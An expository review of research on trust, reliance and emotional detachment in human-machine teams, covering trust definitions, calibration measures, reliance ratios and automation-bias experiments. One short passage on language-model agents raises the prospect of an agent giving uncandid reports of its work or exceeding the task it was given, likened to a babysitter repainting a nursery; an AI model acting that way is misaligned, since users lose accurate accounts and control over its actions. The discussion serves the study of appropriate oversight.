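# Calibrating Trust and Emotional Detachment in Human-Machine Teams

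## Trust, reliance and attachment in human-machine teams

In a human-machine team, one or more people and one or more partly autonomous systems work on a shared task, and each depends on what the other produces. The operator, the person who directs or relies on the machine, has to trust it enough to use it well but still be able to overrule it, switch it off or accept its loss.

Bomb disposal requires an operator to trust a robot while staying detached enough to risk losing it. She works on the device from a distance, using the robot's camera and arm. If she doubts the picture, or doubts that the gripper will close on command, she will work badly or walk up to the device herself, which the robot is meant to prevent. She must also be willing to send the robot where a blast may destroy it, because losing a machine is far better than losing her.

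Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that a bond strong enough for effective and responsible teaming will generally make it harder for the operator to detach from the machine. Military machines should ideally be attritable, meaning cheap and replaceable enough that a commander can accept their loss, and they exist partly to take risks that soldiers would otherwise take. A soldier who risks his life for a robot defeats that purpose, and Wood cites a 2009 press report of bomb-disposal soldiers who came close to doing so. He expects no final solution because each generation of soldiers feels differently about its machines.

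Wood argues this from anecdote and analogy and does not measure how strongly bonding and detachment trade off. The word "bond" also covers several things that can occur separately.

### Five terms

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that another party will help one achieve one's goals where one is uncertain and vulnerable. The definition is widely used, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on research needs for AI in military and other complex work, adopts it. Both conditions are necessary, because someone who already knows the outcome, or who loses nothing if the machine fails, does not need trust.

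Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it, whatever one feels about the machine. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental papers on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, such as accepting or rejecting a recommendation. Trust is one of several causes of reliance. In Lee and See's framework, as the National Academies summarise it, self-confidence, workload and the demands of the task also affect what a person does. For example, an operator with too many screens to watch may follow a system she thinks is mediocre. Experts who are confident in their own judgement may also ignore a system they think is good.

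Experiments support the distinction. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24 recent works on AI decision support. In one, conversational explanations from a language model raised people's trust and confidence but also made them rely too much on the AI's advice. In another, on aligning medical images, people working with the AI made more precise judgments than people working alone, though their reported trust stayed the same. Trust questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

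A machine's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs and behaves under the conditions of use. A robot that grips well on dry concrete may slip in wet rubble, which makes it less trustworthy there whether or not the operator notices. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness.

Attachment is an emotional bond that makes the loss of a particular machine matter to a person beyond its usefulness. Offering an identical replacement is a fair test of attachment, because an attached operator will still want the old machine back, while one who valued it only for its work will accept the new one. Detachment is the ability to overrule, replace or sacrifice a machine without attachment getting in the way. A soldier who is fond of a robot but still sends it into danger when necessary is detached enough for the job. An operator who feels nothing for a machine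 may still fail to overrule it because she overestimates its accuracy. This is overtrust, and teaching her to accept the machine's loss would not correct it.

Short cases keep the terms apart:

- **Reliance without trust.** The only robot on the truck has a camera that cuts out. The operator uses it because the alternative is to go herself, and she checks every movement twice.
- **Trust without attachment.** A pilot in cloud stakes her life on the altimeter. If a technician swaps it overnight for another of the same type, she will not mind.
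- **Attachment without trust.** A team keeps an old robot with a name painted on its side and an arm that sticks. They would be sorry to lose it, and they would not choose it for delicate work.

The altimeter example shows that people can trust a device deeply without being attached to it, so the demands for trust and detachment do not conflict in principle. They conflict if the things that build trust in a robot or an AI system also breed affection for it. Wood has reason to expect this, because he thinks operators come to trust opaque systems mainly through long familiarity, and people grow fond of what they live and work with. Whether that fondness is strong enough to change decisions is an empirical question.

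### The facets of trust

Trust has more than one dimension. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023) describes a short questionnaire that the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman began developing in 2017 to measure trust in people, robots and even animals. They expected to find two kinds of trust, one in what an agent can do and the other more personal and moral. They asked participants to place 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled", "reliable" and "honest", on a scale between the two. The ratings instead fell into four groups, which they named reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. In a follow-up, participants sorted 32 trust-related words and five irrelevant ones into bins for those four traits and a fifth bin for everything else. Agreement on the leading words in each bin ranged from 51% to 88%.

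Two of the four facets, reliable and capable, make up performance trust, and the other two, sincere and ethical, make up moral trust. The first version of the questionnaire has four words for each facet, and respondents can either rate each word or answer "Does Not Fit." People choose that answer more often for simple robots, especially on the moral items.

A later study added a fifth facet, benevolence. Ullman asked 92 people to sort 41 words into unlabelled groups, letting them choose between two and six groups. About three quarters of them made four or more, and the names they gave the groups matched the four earlier facets plus benevolence. The revised questionnaire has 20 items and renames the "capable" facet "competent" and the "sincere" facet "transparent". *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024), which used the new version with a small humanoid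 robot, lists the benevolence items as "benevolent", "kind", "considerate" and "has goodwill".

The evidence better supports dividing trust into two factors than into four or five. When people rate an actual robot or person, their scores on the separate facets often correlate above 0.5, and statistical analysis usually recovers only the performance and moral factors. Malle and Ullman acknowledge this but cite an experiment in Ullman's dissertation, where news about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence score more than the others. People evidently distinguish the facets mainly when they have evidence about a particular one, rather than just a general impression.

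Wood uses the four-facet version to show why a single score can mislead. One hypothetical AI targeting system finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them almost without fail, but takes no account of nearby civilians. Another strikes less dependably because its designers built it to hold back when the expected harm to civilians is high. The second system is less reliable at completing strikes but more ethical. Wood argues that asking which system is more trustworthy hides this difference, which a commander needs to know about. The answer also depends on the mission. A peacekeeping force might find a highly lethal drone untrustworthy, while an army fighting another army might trust the same drone because it kills reliably.

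One objection to the example is that if the task is "strike lawful targets and no others", then holding back near civilians is part of the task, and the second system is the more reliable one. Malle and Ullman accept that one question may be enough when a researcher can specify exactly what the agent is trusted to do. Their facets are useful when nobody can write the full specification in advance, as in combat. An operator who knows only that a system hits what it aims at does not know what it will do in a situation its designers failed to foresee.

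### The dispute over trusting machines

Many philosophers would question the phrase "moral trust in a machine". The modern debate starts with *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), in which the moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. When we trust someone, we depend on their good will, and so accept that they could harm us if it ran out. Mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or self-interest. For example, Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them.

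Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. On Ryan's account, for A to trust B to do something, A must have confidence in B, believe B competent, and be vulnerable to what B does. B must also be able to betray A, and A must expect B to act out of good will or a sense of obligation towards A. An AI system can meet the first three conditions. Ryan argues that it fails the last two because it feels nothing for the person who depends on it and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. A "rational" account of trust drops those two conditions and treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, but Ryan thinks this describes reliance, not trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears the law. The women can predict his conduct, but they would be foolish to trust him.

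Ryan also worries that calling an AI system trustworthy draws attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it, who should answer for its failures. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* reaches the same conclusion for clinical systems, arguing that they can be reliable but not trustworthy. Ryan's test is strict enough to exclude some animals too. He argues that a dog that tears up the couch, like a broken elevator, can disappoint us but not betray us, which makes it harder to use the relationship between dog and handler as a model of trust.

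Good will may be too strict a test of trust, even between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* records the objections that we trust strangers without supposing that they wish us well, and that a confidence trickster depends on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, goes further and argues that people can trust objects. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it at each step. On an ordinary pavement, the same person no longer asks whether the ground will hold, and Nguyen considers this a form of trust. Climbers trust a rope in this way and feel something sharper than disappointment when it fails. Nguyen does not think the rope has done wrong, and he compares the reaction to feeling betrayed by one's own shaking hands.

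The most useful reply for the study of teams leaves open whether machines deserve trust. In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez and colleagues (2025) accept that a robot can disappoint but cannot, strictly speaking, betray. They also cite experiments in which people held robots to norms of conduct and, when the robots broke them, responded much as they would to another person. Many such experiments use scripted scenes on video, so the effect may differ at work. Wood similarly wants operators to view the system as a partner that may act unpredictably, whether or not it is in fact an agent. Ryan would call any resulting trust misplaced. He may be right, and his point about responsibility stands either way. But misplaced trust still affects whether an operator checks a target or overrides a diagnosis, so psychologists have good reason to measure it.

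The dispute also matters to anyone who supervises a machine. Wacquez and colleagues quote the philosopher Lars Hertzberg, who holds that a person who relies on another still judges what the other does, while a person who trusts gives up that role. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) describes a related disagreement about monitoring. On one philosophical view, a person who monitors another cannot be betrayed by them, and so does not really trust them. An influential management theory by Roger Mayer and colleagues treats trust and monitoring as separate. An operator whose job includes overruling the machine cannot give up her judgment in Hertzberg's sense, and if Nguyen's unquestioning attitude became fixed in her, it would be dangerous. Lee and See's definition suits her better, because she can expect a machine to help while still checking that it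 does.

### The machines in question

The systems now in use or under development involve these attitudes to different degrees. Bomb-disposal robots are mostly remote-controlled, and Ryan cites them as examples of "dumb" robots without AI. Their operators need almost nothing beyond performance trust. Yet Wood's stories of soldiers' devotion are about these robots, so people can evidently become attached to machines that have no intelligence.

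Drones that fly with crewed aircraft need some autonomy because a pilot cannot steer several of them while flying her own plane. If they carry weapons, the ethical facet of trust matters alongside the performance facets. The pilot's commander may also plan on losing some of the drones.

Decision aids in medicine and targeting often have no physical body. A doctor is unlikely to grieve for a program that flags tumours. The greater danger is that she will accept its wrong answers or reject its correct ones.

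Language-model agents, which converse with users and carry out multi-step tasks, make the moral facets of trust relevant again. Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance items may be enough for a self-driving car, but that a social robot that uses language may also need the moral items. When an agent reports on its own work, people have reason to ask whether the report is candid. It also matters whether the agent stays within the task it was given. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may be competent and well-meaning, but he has done more than the parents entrusted to him. A software agent with broad permissions can fail its user in the same way.

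The US military envisions intelligent machines as "trusted partners" to their human operators, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's own working definition of trust is narrower: confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. This definition covers only performance trust.

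## What it means for trust to be calibrated, and how it is measured

People can rely on a machine too much or too little. In a 1997 paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect or underuse of a machine "disuse". An operator who misuses a system stops monitoring it properly or lets its output bias her decisions.

Parasuraman and Riley argued that disuse commonly comes from false alarms, which are hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose one bag in a thousand holds a weapon, and a scanner flags every weapon along with 1% of harmless bags. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and a guard who learns this may start ignoring them. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a task without properly considering how the people left in the job will perform. Abuse can lead operators into both misuse and disuse.

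Trusting automation too much or too little can do harm. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also mention paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

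### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Misuse and disuse depend partly on how well trust matches what a machine can do, and Lee and See describe that match with three properties.

- **Calibration** is the match between the level of trust and the machine's capability. An operator who expects a system to be right 80% of the time, when it is right 95% of the time, is poorly calibrated and undertrusts it.
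- **Resolution** is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If fog cuts a drone's recognition of vehicles from 95% to 60%, and the pilot's confidence barely drops, her trust has poor resolution.
- **Specificity** is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A bomb-disposal operator shows functional specificity when she trusts the robot's camera but doubts its gripper. She shows temporal specificity when she starts to doubt the gripper as the rubble gets wet.

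Lee and See use "calibration" in a narrow sense, whereas "calibrated trust" usually also covers resolution and specificity. An operator can be well calibrated in the narrow sense simply by giving every output the same trust, equal to the machine's average accuracy, but that trust has no resolution.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. A predictor is calibrated if, within each group, its confidence in an answer equals how often that answer is correct. Giving the overall average is enough when all cases form one group, but when every case is its own group, the predictor must give the true probability for each one. The same applies to trust, so a claim that an operator's trust is calibrated means little unless we know how finely the cases were divided.

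### When an operator should check

How finely she needs to divide them depends on what she can do with the information. Often her main choice is whether to accept an output or check it first.

Let p be the probability that the output is correct, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, c the cost of a check, and d the chance that a check catches an error. If the operator accepts the output unchecked, her expected loss is (1 − p)L. If she checks, she pays c every time and still suffers the loss when there is an error and the check misses it, so her expected cost is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Checking is the cheaper choice when

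(1 − p)dL > c.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. With L = 100, c = 2 and d = 0.8, checking pays whenever p is below 0.975.

Suppose a machine is right 98% of the time. An operator who knows only this average will never check, because 98% is above the threshold. But the average could combine 99.5% accuracy on the 90% of cases that are easy with 84.5% accuracy on the 10% that are hard. In 1,000 cases, the machine would then make an average of 20 errors, 15.5 of them among the 100 hard cases.

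| Policy, per 1,000 cases | Cost of checks | Loss from uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Check everything | 2,000 | 400 | 2,400 |
| Check 100 cases at random | 200 | 1,840 | 2,040 |
| Check only the 100 hard cases | 200 | 760 | 960 |

The operator who never checks has an accurate belief about the machine's average reliability, but her total is more than twice as high as it needs to be because she trusts the machine equally on hard and easy cases. Checking more cases at random does not help, since 100 random checks raise the total slightly. She does better by telling hard cases from easy ones. Even if she recognises only half of the hard cases and checks those, the total falls to 1,480.

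The rule leaves out the harm that checking can do. Suppose the operator wrongly overrules the machine in 2% of her checks on correct outputs, at the same loss of 100. Checking the hard cases is still worthwhile, but checking everything now brings the total loss to 4,360. An operator who checks a target by looking again at the image that misled the machine may catch few errors. If d falls to 0.1, the threshold drops to p = 0.8, and even the hard cases are no longer worth checking.

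*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind with much the same structure. An AI system rated the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model. The system was right on 87.7% of them, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the system was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human vote for those 280 and the system's ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

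In that experiment cases were sorted by the machine's confidence, so no operator had to judge when to trust it. This will not always work. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that any method of assigning cases to people or machines must be calibrated finely enough to identify where each does better. That becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and impossible when she relies on information the system cannot observe. A doctor who has treated a patient for years, for example, may know that a scan is misleading in a way that no confidence score reflects, so she has to judge for herself when to trust the machine.

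### Two ratios for reliance

Researchers usually test whether people rely on AI appropriately by giving them tasks with known answers. Raees and Papangelis describe two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the AI's advice, and the switch fraction is the share that people change after seeing it. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right, so a person could score high on both by following a bad system.

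A single score that combines responses to right and wrong advice can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people catch errors. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

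Splitting the results by correctness leaves a further problem, because a person who agrees with correct advice may simply have known the answer already. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. They then count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, which gives two ratios:

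- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's correct advice, out of all those in which she was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which she keeps her correct answer, out of all those in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Here is an invented record of 100 decisions.

| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Right in the end | Wrong in the end |
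|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 40%. Under the simpler method, which includes the cases where the AI only confirmed her answer, she accepted 75 of 80 correct recommendations, or 94%. She rejected only 4 of 20 wrong ones, but in 10 of those 20 her initial answer was also wrong.

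Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. In the table, she would get 70 cases right without help and the AI would get 80, but together they get 79. Compared with the AI alone, she lost five cases by ignoring good advice and saved only four by rejecting bad advice. If she had saved two more, the team would have got 81 right and its reliance would have counted as appropriate.

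The two ratios are informative only together. Someone who ignores the AI scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements scores about 70% on self-reliance and 30% on AI reliance, which can look like the result of cautious but discerning judgment. In both cases the ratios add up to 100%. Only a sum above 100% shows that people follow right advice more often than wrong advice. In the invented record, the sum is 115%.

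Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was right half the time. With plain advice, people gave up their own answer 29.6% of the time when the AI was right (relative AI reliance) and kept it 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore gave up their answer about as often when the AI was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right, which is what someone with no ability to tell the difference would do. So the high self-reliance doesn't show that people could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took it as a sign that they could. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 38.9% and left self-reliance nearly unchanged at 69.5%. People then gave up their answer more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong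 (30.5%), which suggests a modest ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Researchers still disagree about how to score reliance on AI. If a person and the AI are both wrong and the person stays wrong, an older scheme counts the case as over-reliance, while Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies using each approach, and two more using a third scheme based on whether the technology's influence was beneficial or harmful. The ratios also treat all errors as equally serious, so they cannot replace the checking rule where a missed bomb is far worse than a false alarm. Of the 22 studies, 20 tested lay people, many of them on tasks outside their expertise.

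### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Both ratios describe behaviour. A person's attitude is harder to observe, and researchers mostly measure it by asking people about it. Some of their questionnaires are well tested. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues validated the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale for current AI applications and developed a three-item version. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters made a system more or less trustworthy, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

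Even a validated scale can combine attitudes that should be measured separately. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) examines the Trust between People and Automation scale, which its designers meant to yield a single score. Earlier tests had found that trust and distrust behave as two independent factors. A single score would make an operator who values a system's speed but is wary of it look indifferent. One of the earlier tests also used only an AI system that behaved well, so it could not show how the scale performs when a system fails.

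Such scores are at best moderately related to what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores followed AI advice more often, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in agreement with the advice. People who drew on the evidence behind the advice tended to have lower scores. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), people used an alarm system that marked items as dangerous or safe to let pass. Those who had trusted it more in training were more likely to act on its "let pass" signals (a correlation of 0.31), but their trust did not predict whether they obeyed its alarms.

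How much people say they trust a system sometimes doesn't match how much they rely on it. In the experiment reported in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024), a system became more reliable for one group and less reliable for another. Trust ratings did not change in either group, but people's dependence on the system rose and fell with its reliability. From the trust ratings alone, researchers could have concluded that nobody had noticed the change. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted AI systems because of their invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still relied on them heavily. The study attributes this reliance to social factors that had less to do with competence and made AI easier to turn to than a human expert.

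In the framework Lee and See adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or the effort of switching it on may outweigh the benefit.

Questionnaires are also a coarse measure of trust, because respondents usually rate a system as a whole but decide case by case whether to rely on it. In the checking example, two operators could give the machine the same high rating even if one checked the hard cases and the other checked at random. Their losses would differ by more than half.

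Some items are also irrelevant to the decision to rely on a system. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) varied how warmly a chatbot spoke and how far it tailored its answers to the user. Of the dimensions of trust the study measured, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted reliance on it, which is one reason to keep the dimensions separate.

General attitudes to automation are an even poorer guide. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire to measure complacency, meaning a general readiness to trust automation. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those with low scores. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using. An organisation that used such a test to screen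 out complacent operators might therefore reject the people best at catching failures.

Behavioural records are also incomplete. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, notes that a transcript records a user's next message but largely misses her private beliefs and later decisions. An operator who accepts an output may be convinced or merely tired. Measurement can also change the behaviour being measured. In the experiment with changing reliability, people gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have altered how they judged it. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios depend on the same procedure.

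Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, found that researchers have no agreed definition of appropriate trust and often confuse it with appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and one can change without much change in the other. In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, which the review describes, information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

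### Undertrust and double counting

An operator can rely on a machine badly for different reasons. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) distinguish undertrust from correlation neglect. Undertrust, in their model, means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. A person shows correlation neglect when they treat the AI's evidence as new even though it repeats what they already know.

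Suppose an analyst sees a shadow in a photograph that looks like a missile launcher, and an AI system also identifies a launcher from the same photograph. If she treats the system's output as independent evidence, she counts the shadow twice. She may then let it outweigh a radio report, known only to her, that the vehicle is a crane.

In the model, a worker chooses between two answers. Her evidence and the AI's are each represented by a number, which is positive if the evidence favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. She multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results, and picks the answer that matches the sign of the total. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that she already has, and a rational worker adjusts the weights for it. The trust parameter, β, is 1 when she gives the AI's evidence the full weight that her beliefs about overlap justify, and less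 than 1 when she undertrusts it.

Kong and colleagues divide her loss of accuracy by imagining a worker who misjudges overlap exactly as she does but has full trust:

- cost of neglecting overlap = accuracy of a rational worker − accuracy of the imagined worker
- cost of undertrust = accuracy of the imagined worker − her actual accuracy

Her total loss is the sum of the loss from undertrust and the loss from overlap. Better calibration can reduce undertrust, and developers can reduce the loss from overlap by training the AI to supply what people tend to miss.

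In the model, more trust can also be harmful. If a worker completely ignores the overlap λ between her evidence and the AI's, and gives the AI's evidence weight β, the AI can make her less accurate than she would be alone. This happens when λ is greater than 1 − β/2 and the AI's capability (how informative its evidence is) is below (β + 2λ − 2)/β times her own. With 90% overlap and full trust, any AI with less than 80% of her capability makes her less accurate. If she gives its evidence half weight, the limit falls to 60%. Her undertrust partly offsets her double counting, so a trainer who corrected only the undertrust would make her less accurate.

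Kong and colleagues tested the model on data from ChatBench, an experiment where online workers answered questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from one of two older language models. Accuracy rose from 61.2% without the AI to 82.4% with it, but workers gave the AI's evidence only about 28% of the weight it rationally deserved. Workers paired with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two, reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% that GPT-4o reached alone. When these workers disagreed with GPT-4o, they followed its answer about 70% of the time. In a simulation, always choosing whichever answer was more likely to be correct meant following GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements, and it raised the team's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points.

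For the weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only the worker's stated confidence and the model's accuracy on each question, whereas the workers could read and judge the model's reasoning. They evidently had some resolution that the rule lacked.

The evidence for double counting is weaker. The estimated overlap was about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, too little to show precisely how well workers allowed for it. The trust parameter also comes from people's choices rather than their attitudes, so it measures reliance by Lee and See's definition.

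### Whether calibration is the right goal

All these measures assume that someone can tell whether the machine was right. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that nobody can tell for many important decisions, and that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it doesn't suit. They use "bidirectional alignment" to mean a process in which people and AI systems work out goals and uncertainties together, each adjusting to the other.

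They imagine a hiker at a fork in a trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The path is shorter, as the tool claims, and the hiker takes it. But it has no trees for shelter, and he slips on the wet ground and injures his head. His trust in the tool's claim about distance was perfectly calibrated, but distance was the wrong basis for his decision, and nothing in the exchange prompted him to consider waiting or turning back.

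Benk and Sokol draw on decision theory's distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, the decision-maker knows the options, the possible outcomes and what she wants. She may not know the probabilities, but she could in principle find them out. In a large world, some of these are unknown and may be unknowable. Calibration needs a settled question, a correct answer to compare trust against, and a standard that doesn't change. In a large world, all three can be missing. The AI may even change what the user wants, and with it the standard she would use to judge the AI.

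They also distinguish levels of decision. A person chooses an option and a strategy for choosing it, such as following a rule, taking small steps or delegating. At a higher level, she decides which goals and alternatives matter. Trusting an AI recommendation is a form of delegation, so it is only one strategy among several. Experiments that only let people accept or reject an answer can't observe the others.

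This objection fairly describes most of the experiments above. Whether a hotel review is fake has a definite answer, and the participants had no say in the question. The objection is weaker against calibration as Lee and See conceived it. They define trust in relation to a person's goals and hold that it matters most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and the situation demands responses that no procedure covers. Their notion of functional specificity also fits the hiker well, because he had good reason to trust the tool about distance and none to trust it about safety in a storm. If he took its recommendation as advice on how to get home unhurt, he overtrusted it.

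Benk and Sokol want AI systems to help people structure decisions and choose strategies, but this would still require trust. A user would have to judge whether the AI's list of options was complete or its account of her goals was accurate. Those judgments are harder to calibrate than a judgment about distance, and mistakes in them may do more damage.

Large decisions also contain smaller ones that turn on matters of fact. No one can say in advance whether a military operation will prove wise, but the vehicle on the screen either is or isn't an ambulance, and a commander needs to know how far to trust the system that identified it. Rough figures are often enough to judge this. In the checking example, if the loss from an error could be anywhere from 50 to 200, the threshold ranges from 95% to 98.75%. Only the hard cases are worth checking throughout that range.

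Benk and Sokol grant that calibration is valuable for well-defined problems but object to its use as a general-purpose standard. They also admit that judging a decision by its process is difficult, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success however carefully he made it. Their point about shifting goals is the hardest to answer. If months of work with a targeting aid change how much risk to civilians a commander accepts, her trust in the aid may look increasingly well calibrated because she now judges its recommendations by a standard it helped to form.

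## Why people trust machines too much or too little, and what corrects it

People usually have to decide how far to rely on a machine before they know how accurate it is. They go by how sure they feel of their own answer and by what they have noticed about the machine, which may be only its voice or its last mistake. These cues are poor guides to accuracy, and they can lead one operator to accept a wrong output and another to reject a right one from the same system.

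### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking or weighing other evidence. It causes errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most experiments measure errors of commission, since it is easy to show people wrong advice and count how many follow it.

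The bias begins as a way of saving effort, because gathering evidence takes time and the machine offers a finished answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how people then monitor both the system and the task less closely than they should and, in severe cases, stick with the machine's answer despite contrary evidence.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, staged a fire to test whether people would trust a robot in an emergency. A robot first led each participant to a conference room. A hidden researcher steered it, in some runs taking it into the wrong room and round in circles on the way, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). The experimenters then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants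 opened the door, they saw the robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building, though they could also have left through the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 followed the robot, including the half who had watched it perform badly a few minutes earlier.

That choice may have been reasonable, since the back exit was real and a robot that wanders on the way to a meeting may still have the right map of the exits. People's choices in the follow-up trials are harder to excuse. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people still did not leave by the route they knew. These trials were small, however, and the whole project used 42 volunteers, mostly students. The researchers suspected that time pressure had led people to treat the robot as an authority figure, because in simulations without a realistic emergency, people had not trusted a robot that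 made mistakes.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images in each of 12 rounds, for 0.65 seconds each. Half the images had an enemy symbol and half had a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its advice had no connection to the truth. Participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

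| | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to kill or withdraw reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. When it agreed with them, they became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

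Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they had little chance to discover that it was guessing. Their one clue was how often it disagreed with them. If a person is right 72% of the time and a machine is independently right with probability q, they disagree with probability 0.72(1 − q) + 0.28q, which equals one half only if the machine is right half the time. But a robot with 90% accuracy would have disagreed in about four of the 12 rounds, and the random one disagreed in six. Few people could have noticed that difference, especially without knowing their own accuracy. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how much people trust an unfamiliar machine by default than of how they learn from its errors. Its participants were students and online volunteers, and the task did not resemble real targeting.

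Self-confidence helps explain who changed their answer after the robot disagreed. In the laboratory experiment, people who kept their answer had started out 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. In the studies that Samu and colleagues review, confident people likewise tended to reject correct advice, while unconfident people tended to accept wrong advice. Judging a machine by how sure they are of themselves can thus lead people to trust it too much or too little.

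Wrong advice from a machine can keep affecting people after they stop using it. In the last of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. They also applied the bias to ambiguous cases. Someone who takes over from a faulty system may therefore be a less independent check than she seems.

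### Complacency after error-free use

Operators become complacent as they stop checking a machine that has given them no trouble. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

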